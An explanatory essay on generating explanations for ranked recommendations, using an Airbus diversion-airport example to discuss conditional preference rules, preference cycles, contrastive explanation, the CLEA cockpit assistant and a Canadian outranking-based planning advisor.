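Sometimes the ranking stays the same while the reason for it changes. If Agen's stop margin were 310 m, Agen would count as safe but would still come last because of its limited medical services. A captain could then reasonably reconsider Agen if the passenger recovered. With a margin of 250 m, Agen would still not count as safe, even if the passenger recovered.

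It is harder to explain why one airport ranks above another when no single rule compares them. Suppose the only rules are "full services are better than limited, all else equal" and "a shorter flight is better, all else equal". Neither rule alone can compare an airport with full services 24 minutes away and one with limited services 30 minutes away, because the airports differ in both respects. The system has to add a hypothetical third airport, with limited services 24 minutes away. The first airport is better than the hypothetical one because it has full services, and the hypothetical one is better than the second because the flight is shorter. *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* calls each step a worsening swap. Two steps are easy to follow, but a pilot has no time to work through a chain of six hypothetical airports.

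Finding the chain can also be hard for a computer. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that the general problem is NP-hard for CP-nets, even when the preferences have no circular dependencies, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of features grows. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) proposes a family of languages that lets designers give up some expressiveness to make queries easier.

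For a diversion, though, ten features with three possible values each make only 59,049 combinations, which a computer can search. The chain is likely to become too long for the pilot to follow before the computation becomes a problem, which is a good reason to write rules that compare real airports directly, as the three in the example do.

### Pairs that no rule decides

Direct rules leave some options unranked if they do not list which features to ignore. Suppose the time rule left crosswind off its list of ignored features. Under the strict logic of cp-theories, it could no longer compare Toulouse with Bordeaux, because their crosswinds differ. Both would still rank above Agen, but no rule would rank one above the other. Bernard and colleagues reduce this problem by treating features that a statement does not use as equal or irrelevant. The pilot then gets more decisions from the same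 rules, but some of those decisions may ignore a difference that the pilot considers important.

The example statements leave another kind of gap. Suppose two airports are equally safe, but one is a 40-minute flight away and has medical services, while the other is 15 minutes away and has none. The statement about medical services does not apply because the flight to the airport that has them is much longer. The statement about the nearest hospital does not apply because one of the airports has medical services. Unless another rule covers this pair, neither airport is ranked above the other.

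A ranked list hides which pairs the preferences leave undecided. According to *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012), a full ranking is consistent with a CP-net if it respects every preference the net implies. If the net puts Agen last and leaves Bordeaux and Toulouse undecided, both "Bordeaux, Toulouse, Agen" and "Toulouse, Bordeaux, Agen" are consistent. Wilson provides techniques for producing such a ranking, which are useful for filling a display. But no preference supports the order they give an undecided pair, so a captain who cited that order as a reason would be relying on an arbitrary result of the program.

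It would be better to show the pair as undecided: "Toulouse 4 min closer, Bordeaux 10 kt less crosswind, no rule chooses between them." The captain then knows which trade-off to make and later justify. This works only if there are few such pairs. Cautious inference from preference statements can leave many options that no other option beats, a problem Wilson (2012) addresses in *Importance-based semantics of polynomial comparative preference inference*. A shortlist limits this problem, but a crew shown five airports with no preference among them gains little from the ranking.

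### How reasonable rules can produce a cycle

The medical rule in the simplified example would send a sick passenger to an airport with full services an hour away rather than to one with limited services ten minutes away. Airbus's proviso that the flight must not be "much longer" prevents this, but it creates a new problem when there are more than two levels of medical service.

In this example, the flight times are still 24, 20 and 14 minutes, and all three airports are safe. Bordeaux has full medical services, Toulouse has limited services and Agen has none. The medical rule now ranks an airport with better services above another if the flight is at most 8 minutes longer. When that rule does not apply, the airport with the shorter flight ranks higher.

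- Bordeaux is better than Toulouse, because it has better services and is only 4 minutes further.
- Toulouse is better than Agen, because it has better services and is only 6 minutes further.
- Agen is better than Bordeaux, because Bordeaux is 10 minutes further and the shorter flight wins.

The preferences go round in a circle, and every airport has another that is better. No ranking can respect all three results.

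A program that does not check for this may still produce a list. One common sorting method takes the airports one at a time and compares each new one with the airport at the bottom of the list so far, moving it up only if it is better. If it reads Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen in that order, it keeps that order, and it does the same if it reads Agen, Bordeaux and Toulouse. The top recommendation therefore depends on which airport came first in the database.

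The explanations would not reveal the problem. In the list "Bordeaux, Toulouse, Agen", the system could correctly explain why Bordeaux is above Toulouse and why Toulouse is above Agen. Both reasons come from the rules, and the copilot could confirm them. The crew would discover the fault only by asking why Bordeaux was above Agen. The system should therefore check every pair before it displays a ranking, and tell the crew if it finds a cycle. Checking five airports takes only ten comparisons.

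Finding the fault before the flight is harder. Wilson derives conditions that guarantee a set of preferences is consistent and gives algorithms for checking them. But Airbus's numerical comparisons go beyond the statements that a cp-theory allows, and whether they produce a cycle depends on the flight times that day, so a knowledge base could pass hundreds of test flights and still produce a cycle on the next one. For example, if Agen were 17 minutes away instead of 14, Bordeaux would be only 7 minutes further and would beat it under the medical rule, and the cycle would disappear.

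With only two levels of service, this pair of rules cannot produce a cycle, because it has the same effect as adding 8 minutes to the flight time of every airport without medical services and then choosing the shortest time. For three levels, the designer can repair the rules by allowing 8 extra minutes for each level of improvement, or 16 minutes for full services over none. Bordeaux then beats Agen as well, and the ranking is Bordeaux, Toulouse, Agen. The repaired rules are equivalent to a numerical score, the flight time minus 8 minutes for limited services or 16 for full services, which gives 8 minutes for Bordeaux, 12 for Toulouse and 14 for Agen.

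### What scoring does better, and what rules do better

Bernard and colleagues place their system among methods that compare two options feature by feature and then combine the results into a preference. A weighted sum instead reduces each airport to one number first and then compares the numbers. Because numbers always have an order, a weighted sum can't produce a cycle, and it leaves only exact ties undecided. It can also let a large advantage on one criterion outweigh a small disadvantage on another without a separate rule for every case. Bernard and colleagues concede that quantitative methods have "a strong competitive advantage".

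In return, they claim that their statements make it easier to get knowledge from experts. Each statement is an independent module that refers to only a few features, mostly in qualitative terms. A pilot can accept or reject "safe before degraded" without knowing the rest of the knowledge base, whereas the effect of one weight depends on all the others. That seems right for a single statement, but a pilot who approved both rules in the last example, one at a time, would have approved a cycle without seeing it, so the designers still have to test the statements together.

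Rules also keep two airports in the same order when the pilot adds or removes a third, provided there is no cycle, because whether Toulouse is better than Bordeaux depends only on those two airports. The equal-weights score in the running example can reverse their order, because it scales each criterion between the worst and best airport on the list. With Agen included, Bordeaux leads Toulouse by 0.05. If the pilot removes Agen, the scales change. Toulouse is then the better of the two on flight time and stop margin, Bordeaux is better on crosswind, and Toulouse leads by 0.25. The copilot could reasonably ask why rejecting Agen had made Toulouse better than Bordeaux. A designer can avoid this by using fixed scales, such as 0 to 60 minutes for flight time, but then has to justify the ends of each scale as well as the weights.

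The repaired medical rule suggests a compromise. The designers could ask pilots how many extra minutes each improvement in medical services is worth, then rank the options by the adjusted times, which rules out cycles. The display could still give the reason in the pilots' own terms: "Bordeaux over Agen: full medical services for 10 extra minutes, limit 16." A captain who thought 16 minutes too long for this patient would know to dispute that limit.

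## Airbus's scheme for specifying explanations as answers to questions

A manufacturer that wants its decision aid to display lines like "Toulouse over Bordeaux: 4 min closer" has to write requirements for them. A supplier then builds the display, and a tester checks it against the requirements. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) offers a vocabulary for writing these requirements. Like the preference rules, it comes from Airbus. An ontology is a set of definitions of the kinds of things a field deals with and how they relate to each other.

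In everyday English, "explanation" can mean a conversation, an act of speaking, a text or a piece of reasoning. EASA's definition refers to "information", which is just as ambiguous. Bernard and colleagues therefore use "explanation" only for the content the pilot receives, whether by voice, text or symbol. This lets a designer specify the content before anyone decides how to present it.

### The three parts of an explanation

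The content consists of an explanandum, an explanans and a discourse relation. The explanandum is the aspect of the system's output to be explained, the explanans is the set of facts that explain it, and the discourse relation is the link between them, such as cause, purpose or justification. In "the aircraft turns right to avoid a cloud", the turn is the explanandum, avoiding the cloud is the explanans, and the relation is purpose. Bernard and colleagues took the relations from a catalogue that the linguists Hovy and Maier compiled in 1992 to describe how the parts of a text fit together.

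In the three-airport example, where the preference rules rank Toulouse first, the parts might be:

| Pilot's question | Explanandum | Explanans | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why has the crosswind figure for Bordeaux changed? | The new figure | A newer weather report has arrived | Cause |
| Why divert to Toulouse? | The recommendation | The passenger would reach full medical services | Purpose |
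| Why Toulouse rather than Bordeaux? | The order of the two airports | Both are safe with full medical services; Toulouse is 4 min closer | Justification |

The pilot normally knows the explanandum (the fact to be explained) already, because the system has just displayed it. The explanans (the fact that explains it) must be true and something the pilot can accept, but it need not be new. Often the pilot learns only that one explains the other. For example, a crew may see both flight times on the screen and still not know that flight time decided the ranking.

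A true statement with the wrong relation fails as an explanation. Bernard and colleagues give the example of an assistant that explains a right turn by stating that the aircraft was designed to make such movements. The aircraft could not turn without that design, but a pilot in flight would not accept it as a reason, because it explains how the aircraft is able to turn and would explain a left turn equally well. The same statement might be useful to an investigator who wanted to know whether the aircraft was capable of the turn. "Toulouse ranks first because it is in the airport database" fails in the same way, since Bordeaux and Agen are in the database too.

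Bernard and colleagues specify an explanation by working out what question the pilot could have asked. The question determines which part of the output needs explaining and which relations would make an acceptable answer. The system can display the answer without the pilot asking the question.

### "Why Toulouse?" and "Why Toulouse rather than Bordeaux?"

Bernard and colleagues expect pilots to want contrastive explanations, like those the preference rules supply. They rely on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller starts from the observation that people tend to ask "why?" when something surprises them, which means they expected something else. Philosophers call what happened the fact and what the person expected the foil. The foil shows what the person does not understand.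 It also shortens the answer, because the explainer only has to give the difference between the fact and the foil.

People often leave the foil unstated. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

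The explanation for choosing an airport also depends on the alternative. The answer to "Why divert to Toulouse?" could be "To get the passenger to full medical services in 20 minutes, with 1,100 m of runway to spare." But Bordeaux also has full medical services and a safe stop margin, so most of that answer would support going there too. The answer to "Why Toulouse rather than Bordeaux?" should be "Both are safe and have full medical services, but Toulouse is 4 minutes closer." If the alternative is Agen, the answer is that Agen's stop margin is short. If the pilot means "rather than continuing to our destination", the answer is that the passenger is ill.

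The philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition makes this requirement precise. As Miller reports it, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name something that helped cause P and point out that nothing equivalent occurred in the events that led to Q not happening. For a ranking, this means giving a criterion on which the two airports differ and which helped to put one above the other. Medical services do not meet the condition for Toulouse and Bordeaux because the airports do not differ on them. Crosswind differs by 10 knots between the airports, but it also fails because the rules ignore it.

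Miller (2018) reports in *Contrastive Explanation* that Temple saw nothing special in contrastive questions and argued that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about a compound fact, "P and not Q". Lipton replied that answering the compound question would require a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the person wants. A pilot who asked about Toulouse and Bordeaux would then get the whole case for one and the whole case against the other, instead of just the four-minute difference between them.

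Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's objection that some "why" questions have no foil, especially those asked out of curiosity. That is plausible for a pilot learning the system in a classroom. In a diversion, the ranked list supplies the foils, so even "Why is Toulouse first?" becomes two comparisons, one with Bordeaux and one with Agen. The exception is an airport missing from the list, because no ranking rule can explain its absence. The system may have considered only the closest few airports.

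Pilots may also want to know why a ranking has changed. Suppose traffic was delaying landings at Toulouse by five minutes, which put Bordeaux first, and the delay has now ended. A pilot who asks "Why Toulouse now, when it was Bordeaux before?" needs to hear that the delay is over, not just that Toulouse is 4 minutes closer. Miller treats this as a separate type of question because it compares two things that happened, whereas a "rather than" question compares something that happened with something that did not. To answer it, the system has to store the earlier data as well as the earlier ranking.

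### When the pilot does not name the alternative

If one pilot asks another only "Why Toulouse?", the second can often guess the foil from the tone of voice. A machine may have to assume a default foil, and Miller suggests the normal case. In a diversion, the normal case could be the second airport on the list, the alternate the crew briefed before departure, or the nearest airport. After an engine shutdown, the nearest suitable airport is the obvious default, because US rules require the captain to justify landing anywhere else.

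The planning textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats an implicit foil more broadly, as any plan that fits the person's beliefs about the machine, and the explanation addresses those beliefs. For instance, if the copilot thinks the stop margin at Agen is 400 m, the system should point out that it is 250 m, even if the copilot has not mentioned Agen. Miller, discussing earlier work of this kind by Chakraborti and colleagues, objects that this is not what social scientists mean by contrastive, because the person has not supplied an alternative. In practice, the system would also need to know what the copilot believes. Asking "Rather than which airport?" takes a few seconds and is more reliable than guessing.

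### Requirements about content and requirements about effect

A requirement can specify an explanation's effect, such as "The explanation shall build trust", or its content, such as "The explanation shall state the fuel saved". Bernard and colleagues prefer content requirements because engineers can implement them and testers can verify them. They want human-factors specialists to translate aims such as convincing the pilot, transferring understanding or building trust into facts and relations that the system can supply.

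The distinction comes from the linguists' catalogue, which separates relations between facts (ideational) from relations that express what the speaker wants to achieve (interpersonal). One sentence can involve both. For example, "You should climb to flight level 300, that will save fuel" links the climb to the saving and is also an attempt to persuade. A tester can check the claimed saving against the flight-plan calculation, but needs a sample of pilots to find out whether the sentence persuades them.

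Trust is also a poor requirement because, as Miller points out, a less likely but more convincing explanation may build more trust than the true cause. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations, in which explanations that covered all the causes but were partly incorrect improved people's understanding of the system but reduced their trust in it.

Even a content requirement needs careful wording. Bernard and colleagues give an example in which an assistant offers Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen, and the pilot asks why it prefers Bordeaux to Toulouse. The answer, "in order to save fuel", expresses the right relation but doesn't tell the pilot whether the saving is 20 kg or 500 kg. Their conditions for a successful explanation also don't require that fuel determined the ranking. If crosswind determined it, the answer could be true and acceptable to the pilot but unfaithful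 to how the system ranked the airports. They expect requirements to rest on the information the system handles, so a designer could add the missing condition: "When the pilot asks why airport A ranks above airport B, the system shall state the criterion that decided their order and both airports' values on it." For Toulouse and Bordeaux, that gives "flight time, 20 min against 24".

Testing only an explanation's content would miss what pilots infer from it. Suppose the display answers the question about Bordeaux with "Toulouse: 4 min closer, full medical services." This is true and meets a requirement to state the flight-time difference, but a pilot could reasonably conclude that Bordeaux lacks full medical services. Miller reviews experiments showing that people readily assume whatever they are told is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict the grades of a student who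 studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant details made less extreme predictions. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been chosen at random. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that equating what a message states with what it makes someone believe is an oversimplification.

To handle a pilot's reply, a system also needs to know the purpose of its explanation, not just the content. *A Problem for RST* (Moore and Pollack, 1992) shows why in its critique of rhetorical structure theory, one of the linguistic theories the Airbus work draws on. In the paper's example, a woman tells a man to come home by five and says they can then get to the hardware store before it closes. He answers that there is no need, because he has borrowed a saw. If she only wanted to make the shopping trip possible, she can drop the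 request, but if she wants him home early for a surprise party, she needs another reason. Her words are the same in both cases, so a system that stored only their content could not choose the right response.

A diversion aid can run into the same difficulty. A pilot who reads that Toulouse is 4 minutes closer might reply that the passenger is now stable. If the 4 minutes mattered because of the passenger, the aid should drop that argument and mention the lower crosswind at Bordeaux. If they mattered because fuel is short, the argument still holds, and the aid should say so. The aid therefore has to record why each fact was relevant.

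Bernard and colleagues have not yet worked out which types of explanation meet which of the pilot's needs, and they report no trial of the scheme. A manufacturer could build and check the system against content requirements, but would still need to test with pilots whether the content has the intended effect.

### CLEA: a designed conversation or a learned one

If an explanation is the answer to a question, a cockpit assistant has to keep track of the questions. After "Why Toulouse rather than Bordeaux?", a pilot may ask only "And Agen?", which makes sense if the assistant has stored Toulouse as the airport under discussion. The dialogue manager, the component that decides what an assistant does next, keeps this record. Khait and colleagues set out to compare two ways of building one for CLEA (Cockpit coLlaborative Embedded Assistant), the Airbus prototype that asks for the reason when a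 pilot wants to divert.

In CLEA, a language module classifies what the pilot said or typed, for example as a request to divert. The dialogue manager uses this classification and the state of the conversation to select an action. A separate server carries out the action and returns a reply, which the assistant speaks and displays. The replies are templates, so a bad dialogue manager could select the wrong sentence but could not generate a new one. Khait and colleagues planned to swap in different dialogue managers and keep the other components nearly the same, so that any difference in performance would come from the manager.

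One version is a hierarchical state machine. Designers draw the possible states of the conversation and the events that lead from one to another, and a state can contain a smaller state machine. After a request to divert, CLEA might enter a state where it waits for the reason. If the pilot answered "medical", it would move to a state where it shows the airports. Each of the assistant's skills has its own machine, and these run in parallel, so a remark from the pilot changes the state of every skill waiting for that kind of remark.

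The other version uses RASA, an open-source framework, and learns from "stories", which are example dialogues between a pilot and the assistant. If the conversation matches a training story exactly, the manager follows that story. Otherwise a neural network extrapolates from the stories, which works better when they are more representative. Supporters consider this approach easier to build and more robust in unexpected situations.

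The state machine and the learned manager would differ most when a conversation departs from the plan. Suppose the pilot has asked for airports for a sick passenger and then reports an engine fire. The state machine responds correctly if a designer has included that transition, and otherwise may stay in its current state. The learned manager might handle the change without a matching story, or might continue with medical services.

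Khait and colleagues drew up their criteria from the way Airbus develops aircraft systems:

| Criterion | What the method must allow |
|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Describing everything in the operational scenarios from which design starts |
| Work with pilots | Early simulation, and models that designers can discuss with pilots |
| Verification | Checks beyond user trials, such as formal methods or simulating system and crew together |
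| Implementation | Running on the aircraft's hardware, operating system and middleware |
| Certification | Meeting EASA guidance on learning assurance and explainability |
| Reproducibility | Reproducing, understanding and correcting problems after entry into service |
| Airline customisation | Adapting the assistant to an airline's own standards |

The state machine appears easier to verify than a neural network. User trials cannot cover every situation, but a program can search all the machine's states and confirm, for example, that a report of fire always interrupts a medical diversion. No similar search covers everything a pilot might say to a neural network between one story and the next.

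The two approaches are closer on reproducibility. Engineers can reproduce a mistake if the network is unchanged and the log is complete, but they may struggle to find the reason for it, and retraining the network to correct one conversation can change others. For customisation, an airline's training captain could write a story more easily than a state diagram, but each airline's retrained version would need checking again.

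The planned comparison was meant to test these expectations about the two methods. Khait and colleagues intended to build the same function both ways, starting with a few simple cases and adding harder ones. They would measure the effort each change took and how well the simulations performed, and pilots would also try the models. The team was open to combining the methods, for example by using state machines to generate stories from which a network could generalise.

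Khait and colleagues presented the project in Toulouse on 1 June 2022. Their proceedings paper, *The Interaction for Pilot Decision Assistance* (2022), still lists the comparison as a next step.

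## A Canadian military planning advisor: generating reasons an expert can check

Canadian researchers designed automatic explanations for a ranking tool long before Airbus published its schemes. Defence Research and Development Canada developed the tool at its Valcartier laboratory for the staff of an air operations centre, who compare plans (called courses of action), often under severe time pressure. In one case the researchers analysed, drug smugglers enter Canadian airspace in peacetime. The staff draw up the plans, usually three to five, and evaluate each on every criterion. The tool ranks the plans, and the commander chooses one. *Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA* (Bélanger and Martel, 2006) describes how the tool could generate reasons for its ranking (MCDA stands for multicriterion decision aid).

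An analyst derived 14 criteria from what the staff look for in a plan. Three concern flexibility, such as whether the plan can adapt if the enemy does something else. Three concern complexity, and six concern risk, including collateral damage and tired personnel. The last two are cost and how long the forces can stay in the operation. The criteria represent a consensus, but commanders emphasise different ones, so users set each criterion's importance themselves.

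### Outranking: support, opposition and veto

The advisor uses PAMSSEM, an outranking method. For every pair of plans, it calculates how well the data support the claim that plan *a* is at least as good as plan *b*, rather than giving each plan a score straight away.

Each criterion has an importance π, and the importances add up to 1. It also has three thresholds. A difference no larger than the indifference threshold *q* does not matter to the user. A difference of at least the preference threshold *p* is a clear preference. If *a* falls behind *b* by the veto threshold ν, then *a* cannot be as good as *b* overall, whatever its other merits. With *d* as the amount by which *a* falls behind *b* on a criterion, the rules are:

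| Shortfall *d* | Support δ for *a* | Opposition D to *a* |
|---|---|---|
| None, or up to *q* | 1 | 0 |
| Between *q* and *p* | (*p* − *d*) / (*p* − *q*) | 0 |
| Between *p* and ν | 0 | (*d* − *p*) / (ν − *p*) |
| ν or more | 0 | 1 |

The program adds up the support, weighted by importance, and reduces the total for each criterion that opposes the claim:

C(a, b) = π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂ + … + πₙδₙ

σ(a, b) = C(a, b) × (1 − D₁³) × (1 − D₂³) × … × (1 − Dₙ³)

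Because opposition is cubed, a moderate opposition of 0.5 reduces the total by only an eighth, while an opposition of 1 reduces it to zero. The program then ranks the plans by net flow, which for plan a is the sum of σ(a, b) over all other plans b, minus the sum of σ(b, a).

Suppose a diversion aid used this method, with an indifference threshold of 2 minutes and a preference threshold of 6 minutes for flight time. Bordeaux is 4 minutes further than Toulouse, so half of flight time's weight would count toward the claim that Bordeaux is at least as good. Agen's stop margin is 850 m shorter than Toulouse's, so a veto threshold of 800 m would prevent Agen from ever outranking Toulouse, a safeguard that a weighted sum lacks.

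### What the advisor told experts and novices

Prospective users who knew multicriteria analysis wanted to see the intermediate results. For them, Bélanger and Martel proposed a short description of the procedure, the tables of support and opposition, and diagrams showing how each input affected the ranking. Users who didn't know multicriteria analysis were not really interested in how the program had reached its ranking. They wanted reasons why it was the best compromise, which is a justification rather than an explanation.

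These users could ask why a plan was first, why it was last, or why it came before another plan. The program would fill in prepared sentences at five levels:

| Level | Reason given for ranking one plan above another |
|---|---|
| 1 | The number and names of the criteria that favour each plan |
| 2 | The criteria favouring the higher plan have more importance in total |
| 3 | Some advantages of the lower plan are too small to be clear preferences |
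| 4 | The lower plan falls behind by the veto threshold on some criterion |
| 5 | There is no simple justification, and the user should consult the expert module |

Bélanger and Martel work through a case with three plans. Every criterion has an indifference threshold of 0.5 and a preference threshold of 1. Only criterion 1 has a veto threshold low enough to matter, at 2.5.

| | Importance | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
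|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Criterion 2 | 0.13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Criterion 3 | 0.54 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Net flow | | −1.07 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

If a novice asks why plan 2 is above plan 1, the answer is that plan 1 falls behind plan 2 by more than the veto threshold on criterion 1. This reason is faithful because, without the veto, plan 1 would have had the stronger claim, with 0.67 against 0.33.

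The program's answer to why plan 3 is preferred to plan 2 is less satisfactory. It would report that criterion 3 favours plan 3, the other two criteria favour plan 2, and plan 3 is preferred because 0.54 is greater than 0.46. A commander can check this in seconds, but it does not explain the ranking. Plan 3 is 2 points behind on criterion 1. This gives an opposition of 0.67, which cuts plan 3's support from 0.54 to 0.38. Plan 2 keeps its full 0.46, so it wins the direct comparison.

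Plan 3 ranks first only because it does so much better against plan 1, by 0.87 to 0.13. If plan 1 became impossible, plan 2 would rank first, but the novice's text doesn't mention this. The equal-weights ranking of airports has the same weakness, since removing Agen puts Toulouse above Bordeaux. An expert could find the problem in the advisor's table of σ values, where 0.46 and 0.38 both appear.

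Level 3 has a different problem, which is that its explanations can be hard to check for a reader who has never heard of a preference threshold. In a second test case, plan 1 ranks above plan 2 even though the criterion favouring plan 1 has an importance of 0.30 and the one favouring plan 2 has 0.37. Plan 2's advantage on its criterion is only 0.8, below the preference threshold of 1, so that criterion still gives plan 1 partial support. The prepared text describes this as weak evidence that plan 1 can be as good as plan 2.

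Bélanger and Martel had not tested the explanations with end users. In informal comments, people without training in multicriteria analysis said the justifications were much easier to understand than the matrices and diagrams. Bélanger and Martel wanted to refine the texts before a formal test, because poor explanations might make users distrust the whole ranking. It was sensible to ask whether the texts were understandable, but an understandable text can still mislead, as the sentence about plan 3 does.

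### Selecting the criteria that settle a comparison

With 14 criteria, even a correct list of reasons is too long to say aloud. An early remedy was to show only the criteria on which an option is very good or very bad. In *Knowledge-Based Explanation in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, Bohanec and Rajkovič (1993) apply DECMAK, a program that does this, to choosing school computers in Slovenia. DECMAK can also list the criteria on which each of two options is better. The reader gets a short list of points on each side, but still has to judge which side is stronger.

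Later researchers wanted the selected criteria to be enough to prove the result. Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane (2012), in *Justifying Dominating Options When Preferential Information Is Incomplete*, worked with a weighted majority, in which one option beats another if the criteria in its favour have more total weight than those against it. *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* (Ouerdane, 2026) gives an example of a sufficient set. One option has four advantages over another, weighted 77, 52, 41 and 37, and one disadvantage weighted 128. The first three advantages total 170. An explanation can leave out the fourth because, even if it had counted against the option, the opposing total would have been only 165.

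With equal weights, selecting a reason for ranking Bordeaux over Toulouse is trivial, because crosswind is Bordeaux's only advantage. "Bordeaux: 10 kt less crosswind" is short and faithful. But to accept it as a reason, a pilot still has to solve the whole problem by judging whether those 10 knots outweigh 4 minutes and 200 m of stop margin together.

### From Toulouse to Bordeaux through an imaginary airport

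A program can break this judgement into smaller ones. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) build a chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next. Neighbouring options differ on only a few criteria, ideally two, so each comparison is a simple trade-off. As with chains of preference rules, the options in between need not exist.

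Toulouse and Bordeaux both have full medical services, so that criterion drops out. The program can then invent an airport between them:

| | Toulouse | Imaginary airport | Bordeaux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 20 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| Stop margin | 1,100 m | 1,100 m | 900 m |
| Crosswind | 18 kt | 13 kt | 8 kt |

The first step gives up 4 minutes for a 5-knot reduction in crosswind, and the second gives up 200 m of stop margin for a further 5-knot reduction. A pilot who accepts both steps has to accept that Bordeaux is better than Toulouse, and can otherwise say which step they reject.

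The steps are valid only if the model already contains the information behind them. Belahcene and colleagues assume an additive model, in which an option's total value is the sum of its values on the separate criteria. If t, m and w are the functions that give the value of a flight time, a stop margin and a crosswind, the two steps require

w(13) − w(18) ≥ t(20) − t(24)

w(8) − w(13) ≥ m(1,100) − m(900)

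In the equal-weights ranking, the weights and scales determine whether each step holds. Five knots are worth 0.104, 4 minutes 0.100 and 200 m 0.059, so both steps hold, though the first does so narrowly.

Often nobody has fixed the weights, and the program has only some comparisons the user has made. Belahcene and colleagues then allow a step only if it holds for every additive model that fits those comparisons. Suppose a pilot said in training that cutting the crosswind from 18 to 14 knots was worth lengthening the flight from 18 to 26 minutes, all else equal. That comparison justifies the first step, which offers a bigger reduction in crosswind for a smaller delay. The second step would need another comparison, between crosswind and stop margin, because the pilot might care much less about going from 13 knots to 8.

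The additive model is an assumption that pilots might dispute. It implies that 5 knots of crosswind are worth the same number of minutes whether the stop margin is 1,100 m or 250 m. A pilot who worries more about crosswind on a short runway does not have additive preferences, so a chain of this kind could misrepresent those preferences.

The choice of imaginary airport also affects how convincing the chain is. With equal weights, both steps are valid for any crosswind between about 11 and 13 knots. At 12 knots, the first step trades 4 minutes for 6 knots and the second trades 200 m for 4 knots. Each step then holds by about 0.025, whereas the first step held by 0.004 in the other version. A pilot might accept this version after rejecting the other one, so rejecting a step doesn't settle whether Toulouse is the better airport.

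It can also show that the model is wrong. Ouerdane (2022), in *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions*, imagines a customer who is told that one watch is better than another partly because it is 20 euros cheaper. The customer does not want the guarantee included in the price, and without it the difference is 5 euros, which the customer considers too little to matter. The customer also decides that a classical style would be more practical, and the seller then recommends the other watch. Including the guarantee was a wrong assumption about the data, whereas the new style was a change of preference. A diversion aid would need to distinguish these before changing its knowledge base.

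### Comparisons with no short chain

Some valid comparisons cannot be broken into trade-offs between two criteria. In an office-rental example from Belahcene and colleagues, the user's earlier answers imply that a short commute, a gym and a large floor area together outweigh low rent, but that low rent outweighs each of them alone. A chain of two-criterion trade-offs would at some point have to give up low rent for just one of the three, and any such exchange would leave the user worse off.

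Where a chain exists, it can be very long. Belahcene and colleagues prove that with three criteria and enough possible values on each, no fixed number of steps is always enough. Their proof alternates between two kinds of small trade-off, each moving one unit at a time, so a large difference takes many steps to cover. In the journal version, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2017) report that chains remain short if each criterion has only two values, such as full or limited medical services. Flight time and crosswind have many values unless a designer reduces them to categories, as Airbus's preference rules do.

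Trade-offs that combine several criteria solve part of the problem. Ouerdane compares two candidates by their grades in seven subjects, weighted by importance. The first candidate is ahead by 126 points in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, and behind by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. The advantages in forensic pathology and genetics are each too small to offset any of the disadvantages. But two statements cover the whole comparison: the advantage in biology outweighs the disadvantages in diagnosis and epidemiology together (126 to 114), and the advantages in forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh the disadvantage in chemistry (76 to 70).

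Ouerdane rates a trade-off of one advantage against one disadvantage as light mental work, and one against several as moderate. When both one-against-several and several-against-one trade-offs were allowed, over 90 per cent of comparisons in artificial data could be explained this way, as could over 99 per cent for a model that predicts whether a tumour is benign. Ouerdane reports no test of whether people can follow these explanations. Finding one is computationally hard (NP-complete) once a trade-off may have more than one criterion on a side, but a diversion has too few criteria for this to matter.

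For the airports, the larger trade-off is "10 kt less crosswind outweighs 4 min and 200 m of stop margin", which replaces two easy judgements with one harder one. The imaginary airport makes the two easy judgements possible by splitting the crosswind advantage in two.

If the user's answers do not support any chain, the program can include a step that is consistent with those answers but not implied by them. Amoussou and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model*. In Ouerdane's hotel example, such a step begins "you might prefer", and the user can confirm or deny it. This is an honest way to handle missing information, but in a cockpit the pilot would have to answer a question while flying to complete the explanation.

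### Does a checkable reason improve the decision?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld wanted to know why explanations so rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. They list 29 experimental tasks from published studies. In 21, the explanation did not enable verification, and the team did not outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In five, the explanation did enable verification, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both even though the explanation did not enable verification, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

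Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results of the studies had been published. The five successful tasks include mazes and factual questions, for which a correct answer is easy to recognise. Most of the failures involved tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, where even a perfect explanation could not reveal the outcome. The difference in results might therefore come from the tasks as much as from the explanations, and Fok and Weld say that most tasks do not allow easy verification.

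One of Fok and Weld's conjectures applies directly to rankings. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI recommends the one with the shortest path. They expect that drawing only the path to that exit would not help, because a person could not tell whether another exit was closer, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this, but the logic is sound. By the same logic, an explanation that compares Toulouse with the other airports should be more useful than one that only describes Toulouse.

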